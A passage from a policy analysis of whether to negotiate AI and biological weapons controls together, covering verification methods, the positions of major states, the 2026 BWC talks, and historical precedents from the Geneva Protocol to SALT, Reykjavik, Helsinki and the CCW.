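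Such software could still be useful. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests a one-year voluntary trial in which an AI system would read confidence-building reports, scientific papers, patents, budgets and procurement notices in many languages. The system might flag a sudden change in a laboratory's purchases or a drop in its publications. A human analyst would review each flag, and a government could then ask for an explanation under Article V. NTI supports a similar use of AI and plans its own pilot.

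When scientists stop publishing on a subject, it can be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he correctly guessed they were building a bomb. But Flerov was watching one small field with a few famous researchers. A biologist may stop publishing for ordinary reasons, such as losing a grant or taking a job at a company.

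Governments could therefore use the system to decide where to ask questions, but not to establish that a state was keeping the treaty. It would have the most data on countries that publish the most, and might flag them more often for that reason. It could use restricted reports only if the states concerned allowed it, and a government with something to hide could supply false data, as the Soviet Union did in its reports of the late 1980s. Software also can't monitor activity inside a building without sensors there. UNIDIR reports that researchers in Hamburg are training a model to detect when the bacteria in an industrial fermenter differ from the expected strain, but they would first need permission to install the sensors.

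Fluegel accepts that AI won't close the gap in the BWC but argues that diplomats should use the speech to keep the US government interested in the convention. That was reasonable advice in December 2025, but little came of it. Revill and colleagues identified the larger obstacle in 2022, when they warned that even excellent verification technology is of little use without an accepted procedure for invoking it.

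### What the two fields could share

Many of VEREX's 21 measures would also work for AI. Inspectors in both fields could compare declarations with trade records and satellite images, interview staff and audit accounts. How well these methods work varies a great deal.

| Method | Laboratories | Large data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | Weak, because a small weapons plant can look like any other building | Useful, because power and cooling equipment is visible |
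| Tracking equipment | Weak, because fermenters are common and have many uses | Strong for new chips from the main factories, weak for older stock |
| Auditing records | Can show unexplained purchases or production | Can show unexplained computing |
| Interviews and informants | Often the best evidence of purpose | Useful for finding hidden sites and false records |
| Physical samples | Can identify an organism, but not why it is there | No real equivalent |
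| Repeating the work | Slow and sometimes dangerous | Practical for short parts of a training run, once secure equipment exists |

AI and biological inspections could share the staff who process declarations, study satellite images, trace exports, conduct interviews and guard confidential information. They could also share lawyers and the rules for managed access, which allow a host to conceal secrets unrelated to the treaty. The shared staff would need some training in both subjects, but interviewers, for example, would not need to be virologists.

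Biological and AI inspectors could not do each other's jobs. Taking a sample from a high-security laboratory without contaminating it or becoming infected requires years of practice that a chip engineer does not have, and a microbiologist is unlikely to spot a forged AI training log. They would need to work together, however, to test whether an AI model gives dangerous help with biology. Virologists must judge the model's answers, while AI engineers must make sure that the developer has supplied the right model and has not limited its performance.

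A shared staff would therefore save some money on administration but much less on inspections. It also would not give states equal confidence in the treaty's AI and biological weapons provisions. With the same access and budget, inspectors could probably say with some confidence that nobody was training a very large model at a declared site, but if they found no violations in a country's laboratories, they could not conclude that there were none.

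## Which states would have to agree, and what each wants

Inspectors can enter a laboratory or a data centre only if the government there has agreed. For biological weapons, nearly every government has to agree, because a terrorist group could look for the country with the weakest controls. Almost all of them have already joined the BWC. Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, and CBW Events (2025) noted that every country in the Asia-Pacific region was now a party.

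Far fewer governments would have to agree on advanced AI than on biological weapons, and the United States and China matter most. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15%. A limit on training that both countries accepted would cover most of the leading developers. If either refused, the other would almost certainly refuse too.

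The treaty would also need the agreement of the places that make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the best AI chips, South Korean companies make most of the fast memory those chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Countries that host large data centres would also have to join, because developers could otherwise move their training there. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia are all building such centres.

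Taiwan could not simply sign the treaty, because China claims the island and most governments do not recognise it as a state. One precedent for working around this is the agreement, also involving the United States, under which IAEA inspectors have checked Taiwan's nuclear plants for decades, although Taiwan is not a member of the agency. China has tolerated that arrangement, but it might be less willing to accept one that covered the island's most valuable industry.

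Companies cannot join a treaty, but they own most of the large data centres and can lobby against inspections. Some of their leaders worry about the technology, including Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who warned in November 2026 that people could lose control of superintelligence, according to VOA. A company that shares this worry might still resist admitting foreign inspectors. In the United States, the president also needs two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty.

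Negotiators use a treaty's entry-into-force clause to set which states must ratify it before it takes effect. The BWC needed 22 ratifications, including those of Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 lists 44 states that must all ratify it, and thirty years later it is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. If a joint treaty on AI and biological weapons had a similar list, either country could hold up the new laboratory rules for everyone else by refusing the AI rules.

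### The United States

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, VOA reports. He called the technology "almost completely good", but said it had "some bad elements" that need watching. His administration had already taken this position. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. After the September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said that the country was not "putting on brakes", according to CBS News. An international compute limit has no chance while this policy lasts.

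The United States might more readily accept a rule limited to biology. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI could give malicious people new ways to make pathogens. It called for screening of DNA orders and government tests of the most capable models. These measures are domestic, but they show that the White House accepts that the hazard is real and will regulate part of it.

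On biological weapons, the United States complains that other countries cheat. In its 2024 report on arms-control compliance, the State Department judged that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes and raised concerns about China and Iran. The public version contains little of the evidence. Inspectors might help settle such accusations, but the United States remains wary of binding verification. These positions are easier to reconcile if the administration still believes, as the US government did in 2001, that inspectors would miss the real cheats. Its AI verification proposal has not yet supplied an alternative to inspectors.

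American positions also change. In 2022 the United States advocated endorsing the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for biologists that Chinese and American institutions had helped to write. Guthrie (2025) records that by 2025 the United States could not accept a paragraph that endorsed them without mentioning any other guidelines. In August 2026 it proposed deleting the reference. CBW Events reports that China had already given up "endorse" but would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". This four-year reversal over a voluntary code gives other governments reason to ask how long the United States would keep to a much more demanding agreement.

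### China

China says it wants international rules for AI, preferably made at the United Nations. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussing a UN institution for AI and called for joint efforts to keep the technology from terrorists and organised criminals. It also objected to countries using technological monopolies to hold others back. China has since tried to organise the countries that share this complaint. It formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026).

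None of this commits China to slowing its own developers. In August 2025 its State Council set a target of more than 90% adoption for new AI devices and agents by 2030, which suggests the government is not about to ration computing power. Chinese officials do, however, recognise the biological hazard. A safety framework published in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator lists the spread of knowledge about biological weapons among the risks of AI.

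Beijing's strongest grievance is about chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, and that two Chinese ministries objected. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If a treaty capped computing power or tracked chips while these controls continued, Beijing would probably see it as a way to make the American lead permanent.

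China supports adding a legally binding verification protocol to the BWC, which the United States resists. In October 2021 the Chinese and Russian foreign ministers jointly called for such a protocol and demanded explanations of American military biological work at home and abroad. China risks little by supporting inspections as long as the United States blocks them, and it is unknown how many laboratories China would open to inspectors if the United States dropped its opposition.

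### Russia

Russia has little of the computing power that leading AI models need, so an AI agreement could begin without it. A stronger biological weapons agreement would need Russia from the start, given the size of the Soviet programme and the military institutes that have stayed closed to foreigners since.

Russia alleges that the United States used laboratories in Ukraine for military biology. The United States says it was paying for public health and for the safe storage of old pathogen collections. In March 2022 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the United Nations knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. When the Council voted that November on Russia's request for an investigation, only China voted with Russia.

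The accusation now underlies a Russian proposal in the BWC talks that parties report their overseas military laboratories as one of the confidence-building measures. In August, Russia pressed for wording that would keep the proposal under consideration. The proposal is a sensible transparency measure in itself, though the United States would have the most to report.

Russia has also used procedure to stop discussion. The BWC's annual meeting in December 2025 opened and closed on the same day after Russia repeated objections it had raised in each of the two previous years, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia. But Russia does not oppose every new treaty in this field. In 2016 it proposed a convention against chemical terrorism, then widened the proposal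 to include biological terrorism.

### Europe, India and the demand for technology

The European Union already regulates AI by law, and ASML gives the Netherlands influence over chip production that few countries can match. In the BWC, the Union's influence comes largely from money. Delegates want a fund to help poorer parties with needs such as laboratory safety, but in August the United States objected to taking contributions from donors that are not states parties. This objection covers the Union, which is not a party although all its members are. Dutch diplomats answered that if the Union could not pay, the Netherlands probably wouldn't either.

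India asked in August for any verification to apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner for all states parties". It has always refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because that treaty creates two classes of parties. An AI treaty that froze training at today's level would similarly divide states, leaving the largest models with those who had built them first, and India would very likely object for the same reason.

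Many developing countries want technology in return for new obligations. They base this demand on Article X of the BWC, and some want a way to challenge a refused export licence. Exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves which sales might help a weapons programme. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists this dispute among the issues that delegates still deeply contested after the August session, and CBW Events calls it probably the hardest.

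In August the delegates agreed on one paragraph about restrictions on transfers after rewording it to recall what earlier review conferences had said. Developing countries had already made a concession on the fund for poorer parties. India reminded the meeting that the original plan required every party to contribute, and that contributions had become voluntary to help reach consensus. Developing countries may want a firmer commitment before they also accept inspectors.

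Small governments also lack staff to send to negotiations. When the chair split the August talks into parallel groups, five groups met on the same day, and some smaller delegations said privately that they could not follow everything. Several had only one person available most of the time. Adding compute thresholds and model tests to the agenda would make these delegations even more dependent on larger countries' experts.

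### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. It would be the first under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). At their Washington summit in September, they set up the Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what either side would tell the other.

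The channel could still be useful for a biological emergency. If an American company found that someone in China had used its model to design a pathogen, the two governments would at least have somewhere to discuss it. They would have to agree beforehand that such a case counts as an AI incident.

The White House promised the next exchange by November, which The Korea Times took to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. At that meeting on 19 November, according to the Chinese account carried by Global Times, Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI.

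VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The omission matters because Bessent described the agreement in two ways in the same interview. At one point he said it covered "any military decisions" made with AI, and at another only the launch of a "major military operation". An AI system that picks out targets during a battle might violate the first version but comply with the second. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi reached a much narrower understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House did include that in its published account of the meeting.

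China and the United States may agree on a phrase without agreeing on what it means. Both governments say that they are building a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for it. But Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) compares the two sides' accounts of the May summit and concludes that they meant different things by the phrase. She writes that Washington promoted deals after the summit, while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

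President Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for a three-way meeting on the same day. Trump had urged in September that the three countries hold arms-control talks, and their governments have the most say over a stronger ban on biological weapons. The resulting *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) has four points, which concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, the International Criminal Court, and nuclear weapons. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation, but the text doesn't mention AI or biological weapons. *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) reports that they did not agree on any nuclear reductions or a timetable for negotiating them.

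The great powers discuss AI between two governments, nuclear weapons among three, and biological weapons with nearly every government. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They will probably spend more of that meeting on chips and their trade truce, which lasts only until 10 January 2027, than on pathogens.

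### The talks in Geneva

As of 4 December 2026, the BWC working group had not yet held its final session, which UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists for 7–11 December. The group failed to adopt a report a year earlier and gave itself three more sessions. The parties to the convention will hold their annual meeting on 14–16 December, where they are due to choose dates for the 2027 Review Conference.

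By the secretariat's count, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the draft report's text by the end of the August session. That figure overstates how close the group is to finishing, because every paragraph remains provisional until delegates accept the whole report. The group works by consensus, so any one state can block the report. The unsettled text includes two questions that the chair had put aside because views were so far apart: whether the bodies the report would create must also work by consensus, and how much authority the annual meeting should have.

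Two of the proposed bodies are directly relevant to a combined treaty. One would review developments in science and technology. Its experts would report every year and could set up temporary groups on particular subjects, which would give the BWC a regular place to study AI. The other would organise assistance under Article X. Delegates have rearranged the text so that the two decisions mirror each other, which CBW Events takes as a sign that governments closely connect them. In practice, the states that most want scientific advice would have to help pay for assistance in return.

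The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, wants the 2027 conference to be able to put parts of the report into effect at once, because anything it only starts to prepare might have to wait until the next conference in 2032. That five-year delay would be very long compared with the pace of AI.

CBW Events doubts that many governments would pay for another four years of talks if the December session fails. Some individual delegates have begun to wonder about using the Geneva Protocol of 1925 instead. Its parties could add investigations of alleged attacks to it, and it has no equivalent of Article X to argue over. Developing countries base their claim to technology on that article, so it is hard to see why they would agree to give it up.

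### Unofficial agreement on the overlap

Experts without the power to commit their governments have made more progress. In February 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which has close ties to the Chinese foreign ministry, published their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*. It came out of Track II talks, in which specialists explore ideas that officials are not ready to discuss.

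The two organisations made seven requests. They want countries to jointly assess the risks where AI and biology overlap, develop technical safeguards for AI tools used in biology, and require screening of DNA orders and customers. They also want rules against "mirror life", hypothetical organisms that would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things and that immune systems might fail to recognise. The other three requests are for cooperation against misuse by non-state groups, standards for overseeing dual-use research, and training for young specialists.

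The statement is useful partly because it is specific. The US government has since taken its own step towards the fourth request, with the November policy on DNA orders for federally funded research. But the statement deals only with private groups. It contains no accusation that a state has a weapons programme, no proposal for inspecting laboratories, and no limit on the size of AI models. These omissions probably made it possible for both organisations to sign.

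In March 2024, scientists at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing signed a list of "red lines" for AI. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the field, and Andrew Yao, one of China's leading computer scientists. One red line was that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. The signatories also asked governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. The red line on weapons is close to the capability rule that a treaty on AI-assisted weapons would need, and it had prominent supporters in both China and the West.

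### Where interests match

The powers are closest to agreement on stopping private groups from using AI to make biological weapons. Washington and Beijing both worry about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, as South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) noted in May, and Russia's old proposal on biological terrorism suggests it has a similar concern. Such a rule would not require any of them to open a military laboratory to outsiders or give up an AI model it uses itself.

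| Possible rule | United States | China | Russia | Many developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep private groups from using AI to make biological weapons | Supports the aim and has begun domestic rules | Supports the aim | Has proposed a treaty on biological terrorism | Probably willing, if others help with the cost |
| Binding inspections of laboratories | Resists | Supports on paper | Supports on paper | Often supportive, but want technology in return |
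| International limits on training AI models | Opposes | Has not offered any | Not a leading developer | Likely to resist limits that preserve others' lead |
| Fewer controls on exports of sensitive technology | Opposes | Wants better access to chips | Objects to sanctions | Want better access to equipment and materials |

Many states have declared support for laboratory inspections, and the United States is the main declared opponent. If it changed its position, China and Russia would have to show, for the first time since 2001, whether they would accept inspections. No great power supports limits on AI training. The United States and China do share an interest in avoiding AI accidents and unintended war, and the incident channel and the spoken agreement on military decisions both serve that interest without restraining development.

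Export controls divide governments in much the same way in both fields. China objects to American limits on chips, and many developing countries object to Western limits on biological equipment. In a single negotiation, they could support each other's complaints, and the United States would face a larger group asking for access to technology before accepting any new rule. The United States could try to split that group by offering biological equipment to the poorer countries, which would be a much smaller concession than selling its best chips to China.

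## Past negotiations between rivals that joined several subjects

Governments have traded concessions on one subject for concessions on another many times. Eight past or current negotiations are similar enough to a joint negotiation on AI and biological weapons to be worth comparing. Each joined subjects that states could have handled separately, and in most the important parties were rivals. Together they cover most of the forms a single agreement could take, from one common text to a framework with protocols.

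These eight cases are a small sample, and not a random one, because negotiations that produce a treaty leave a long record. Those that try to settle everything tend to end without one and leave less of a record. In 1961, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on principles for eliminating all weapons of mass destruction as part of general disarmament, but no such treaty followed. None of the eight cases restrained a technology led by private companies. Governments owned the missiles, germs and nerve gas, and could give them up by ordering their own staff to do so.

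### Chemical and biological weapons, 1925 to 1993

The closest case is that of chemical and biological weapons, which diplomats joined in one treaty, spent years trying to join in another, and then split. A conference on the arms trade met in Geneva in May and June 1925 and drafted a protocol against using poison gas in war. The conference included bacteriological warfare as an afterthought. Poland suggested adding it, according to Tuzmukhamedov's legal introduction to the Biological Weapons Convention, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*.

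The delegates gave up little by adding germs to the Geneva Protocol, because it banned only the use of such weapons and created no inspectors. Many states also reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so they had promised only not to use the weapons first. Diplomats still treated gas and germs differently. From 1932, a League of Nations conference discussed a draft disarmament treaty under which states would have renounced gas "subject to reciprocity" but bacterial warfare "unreservedly". The conference never produced a treaty.

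By the 1960s governments wanted to ban the possession of chemical and biological weapons as well as their use, but negotiating the two together slowed the talks. Both superpowers held large stocks of nerve gas that their generals thought they might need, and American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Biological weapons had far fewer defenders, but a treaty covering both had to wait for agreement on chemical weapons.

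Britain proposed separating biological weapons from chemical ones in a working paper of 6 August 1968, listed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*. According to Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, a minister told the House of Lords the next year that the government expected to make more progress by treating the two subjects separately, and that there was perhaps a greater need to deal with biological weapons, given the consequences of using them. Britain's draft treaty of 1969 covered biological weapons alone but committed the parties to keep negotiating about chemical ones.

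The Soviet Union and its allies responded with a draft that banned both biological and chemical weapons, and many non-aligned countries preferred this joint approach. Its supporters argued that banning biological weapons alone would reduce the pressure on governments to give up chemical weapons, and might even make chemical weapons seem acceptable. The argument suited the Soviet Union, which wanted to embarrass the United States over Vietnam, but it was fair, and events over the next twenty years gave it some support.

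On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons but kept chemical weapons for retaliation. He extended the decision to toxins in February 1970. He had asked for nothing in return, so Moscow no longer had any American biological weapons to bargain for. The United States still wanted a treaty to bind other countries to a policy it had "already adopted unilaterally", as Kissinger told Nixon in 1971 in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*.

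On 30 March 1971, after two years of criticising the British draft, the Soviet Union submitted its own draft treaty on biological weapons alone. The Press' *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971) called the move "a sudden change in policy". A British minister told Parliament that the Soviet government now accepted the basis Britain had advocated since 1968 (Hansard, *Treaty on Chemical and Biological Warfare*).

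American officials had a theory about why Moscow gave up a formal link between chemical and biological weapons. *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, written on the day of the Soviet move, reports that Moscow's ambassador had earlier hinted at it. He had said that a change would be possible when the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol, an older treaty covering both kinds of weapons that it had signed in 1925 but not ratified. On this reading, Moscow dropped the link because it expected the United States to act on the protocol. The Senate approved the protocol only in December 1974, on the same day as the BWC.

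A guess made in Washington within hours is weak evidence of Soviet motives. Soviet leaders soon began hiding a much larger biological weapons programme, so they may have wanted the treaty because it had no inspectors.

The talks moved quickly once biological weapons were separated from chemical weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts on 5 August 1971, and the UN General Assembly approved the result by 110 votes to none on 16 December, less than nine months after the Soviet Union changed its position. The two governments had still disagreed on some details in March. Kissinger's memorandum shows that Washington still planned to reject Soviet clauses implying that the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides. Because gas was left to a separate negotiation, the two governments could leave that dispute unsettled.

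The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, almost 21 years after the BWC. The BWC's preamble calls the convention a first possible step towards a ban on chemical weapons, and Article IX obliges the parties to negotiate one in good faith but sets no deadline. During the delay, Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians, and in 1987 the United States resumed making chemical weapons. An earlier treaty might not have stopped Iraq, which was already breaking the Geneva Protocol, but the delay confirmed part of what supporters of a joint treaty had feared.

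It is harder to say how much the separation weakened verification. The British draft had banned the use of biological weapons and provided for the UN Secretary-General to automatically investigate any complaint of their use. Negotiators worked from the Soviet draft, which left out the ban, and the automatic investigation was dropped. Britain refused to sponsor the agreed text, according to a Financial Times headline of 6 August 1971 in the CBW Events list. That November a member of Parliament asked the government to try to restore the investigation at the United Nations (Hansard, 1971), but the treaty opened for signature without it.

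The United Nations later built a similar procedure outside the BWC. According to The Trench (2018), the Security Council and the General Assembly endorsed that procedure in 1988. The same history traces the BWC's Article VII, on helping a country that has suffered an attack, to Britain's 1968 paper. That provision also disappeared from the draft, but negotiators restored it just before they finished.

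Neither the British nor the Soviet draft on biological weapons provided for inspectors, so separating biological from chemical weapons did not remove inspectors from the treaty. Kissinger explained that on-site inspection "could not possibly be effective without also being extraordinarily intrusive", for Americans as well as Russians. All the agencies in Washington considered a complaints procedure "the only attainable system and hence adequate", because they thought the weapons were of doubtful use anyway. The procedure was not adequate just because it was the only one attainable, as the Soviet programme later proved. The reasoning would be weaker still for AI, because few people doubt that advanced AI is useful.

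A joint treaty might eventually have provided inspectors for both chemical and biological weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international security arrangements to find lessons for AI. It concludes that an AI agreement would probably need strong verification, which the OPCW has and the BWC lacks. But chemical weapons inspections became acceptable only as the Cold War ended, and talks on inspections for the BWC failed eight years after the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature. If one negotiation had still covered both kinds of weapon in 1993, the difficulty of inspecting laboratories might have delayed the chemical treaty. Separating them therefore produced a ban on biological weapons two decades early, and probably gave up little more than a chance of a better one later.

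AI and biological weapons would make a similarly uneven pair, since nearly every government has renounced biological weapons but no leading power wants to limit AI. Biological weapons were the easy half in 1971 because nobody insisted on inspectors. A new agreement on them would have to deal with inspection, so neither half would be easy today.

### SALT I: two agreements signed together

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union opened in November 1969. They covered long-range nuclear missiles and the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems meant to shoot them down. Strategists reasoned that if one side built a good defence, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm it, so a limit on missiles alone might not last.

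The Soviet negotiators wanted to agree on missile defences first. The Americans worried that they would then lose their leverage over the fast-growing Soviet missile force. In May 1971 the two governments announced a compromise in which they would concentrate on an ABM agreement and agree on some limits for offensive missiles at the same time.

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two documents in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty had no end date and allowed each side two defended sites, with up to 100 interceptors per site. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Under its terms, the Interim Agreement could take effect only when the governments exchanged their ratifications of the ABM Treaty. Both took effect on 3 October 1972.

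The texts of the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement did not make either one depend on the other. The American delegation tried to link them by declaring that the United States might leave the ABM Treaty if no fuller agreement on offensive missiles followed within five years. No such agreement followed, and the Interim Agreement expired in 1977, but the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty until 2002. The Interim Agreement's missile freeze counted launchers and not warheads, so both sides put more warheads on each missile.

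The conditions behind SALT I would be hard to reproduce. Only two governments had to agree, each wanted the half of the deal that the other was reluctant to give, and both halves were part of one military problem. Checking was also simple because, as Tuzmukhamedov notes, the superpowers' treaties relied on satellites, radars and other equipment that needed no access to the other side's territory. Satellites can count missile silos and radar sites on the same pass, but they cannot distinguish a vaccine plant from a weapons plant or show what a data centre is computing.

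### Reykjavik and the missiles that Gorbachev let go

In the 1980s the superpowers tried to link subjects more closely. Soviet negotiators had walked out of talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1983, when new American missiles began arriving in West Germany. In January 1985 the two foreign ministers, George Shultz and Andrei Gromyko, agreed to new talks on long-range nuclear weapons, intermediate-range missiles and weapons in space. Separate groups would discuss each subject, but the governments would resolve all three "in their interrelationship".

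Moscow cared most about space. President Reagan had started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defences, some of which would be in orbit. Linking the subjects let Soviet leaders offer missile cuts that Washington wanted in return for limits on SDI.

Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to a major bargain at Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. They agreed in outline to halve their long-range arsenals and to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Gorbachev insisted that SDI research stay in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and because each part of the deal depended on the others, the two men went home without an agreement.

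On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately from the rest of the package. Two weeks earlier the physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently back from internal exile, had argued in public that SDI would not work and that the Soviet Union should not hold up missile cuts because of it. How far he influenced Gorbachev is uncertain. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on 8 December 1987, a little over nine months after the issues were separated. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, with each other's inspectors watching.

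Talks on the other subjects took longer. In 1989 Moscow stopped insisting that a deal on space weapons come first, and Moscow and Washington signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in 1991. They never concluded a treaty on space defences.

Linking missile cuts to limits on space weapons brought the Soviets back to negotiations in 1985, and the terms discussed at Reykjavik helped negotiators finish the 1987 treaty. But while the link lasted, a disagreement about unbuilt space weapons blocked the removal of missiles that both sides were ready to destroy. In a treaty covering both AI and biological weapons, a disagreement over AI training limits could block laboratory inspections in the same way.

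Keeping subjects separate also carries a risk, because a government can abandon a narrow agreement over issues it leaves out. Wasil and colleagues recount that when Russia suspended New START, its most recent nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, President Putin cited Western support for Ukraine, which the treaty did not cover. They also describe the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left in 2018. The Trump administration complained that the deal was too weak on nuclear matters and that it ignored Iran's missiles and its role in regional conflicts.

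### Helsinki: borders in exchange for human rights

The Helsinki Final Act of 1 August 1975 joined the widest range of subjects. Its 35 signatories included the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and almost every other European country. Diplomats sorted the subjects into "baskets". One dealt with security and borders, another with trade and science, and a third with issues like reuniting families and letting journalists travel.

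The Soviet government wanted the West to accept Europe's postwar borders. Western governments wanted freer movement of people and information. The principles in the security basket also included respect for human rights. Delegates worked on the baskets in parallel and every text needed consensus, so the Soviet government could not get its paragraph on borders and then refuse the rest.

The subjects stayed linked until signature because the Helsinki Final Act was not a treaty. The signatories stated that it was not eligible for registration with the United Nations as one, and no parliament had to ratify it. Governments could therefore promise things that they would probably have refused to make legally binding. But no court could enforce the human-rights promises, and within a few years Soviet police had arrested many of the citizens who had formed groups to monitor their government's compliance.

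The Final Act provided for follow-up meetings, and Western governments used them to raise the arrests repeatedly. The military provisions, which began with little more than advance notice of large exercises, also expanded. At a conference in Stockholm in September 1986, the Soviet Union accepted inspections of military exercises on its own territory, with no right to refuse them. A loose political text can evidently lead to inspections, though in this case it took eleven years and a new Soviet leader.

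Western governments had tied the Helsinki talks to a separate negotiation on cutting troops in central Europe, which opened in Vienna in 1973. The West had used up its leverage getting the troop talks started, so it had none left to secure an agreement, and the talks closed in 1989 without one.

### A framework with optional protocols

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) covers weapons that are unusually cruel or hit civilians indiscriminately. Its first three protocols dealt with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. Later protocols added blinding lasers and explosives left behind after a war.

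A state can join the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons by accepting any two of its protocols, so refusing one does not hold up the others. The United States joined in 1995 with only the protocols on undetectable fragments and mines, and accepted the one on incendiary weapons in 2009. If the protocols had been a single text, it might have stayed out until then.

The framework's weakness is that its parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a new protocol for everyone. When the parties agreed only on modest new rules for landmines in 1996, Canada and other dissatisfied governments negotiated a complete ban outside the framework, which opened for signature in 1997. A similar group did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties have many parties, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

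Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, are now testing the convention again. Before the review conference of November 2026, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from a text that government experts had been drafting. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted among them 66 of the convention's parties, just over half. According to a United Nations transcript, the experts' chair told a preparatory meeting that they had adopted their report by consensus on 4 September.

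Shortly before the conference, seven countries, including Brazil, proposed that the parties start negotiating rules. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, also chairs the BWC working group. The proposal failed, and Meyer concluded that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. The parties instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from reviewing how well the existing convention was working.

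In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, had supported a call for negotiations. The same subject got no mandate under a consensus rule. A framework treaty on AI and biological weapons would have the same problem if it copied that rule, which the BWC's delegates already follow. Majority voting would make the protocols easier to adopt, but the states with the most advanced AI could ignore them.

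### What the Security Council can impose

The Security Council can bind every UN member by acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, in which case states need not negotiate. On 3 April 1991, five weeks after an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, the Council adopted resolution 687. It required Iraq to give up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as well as ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres.

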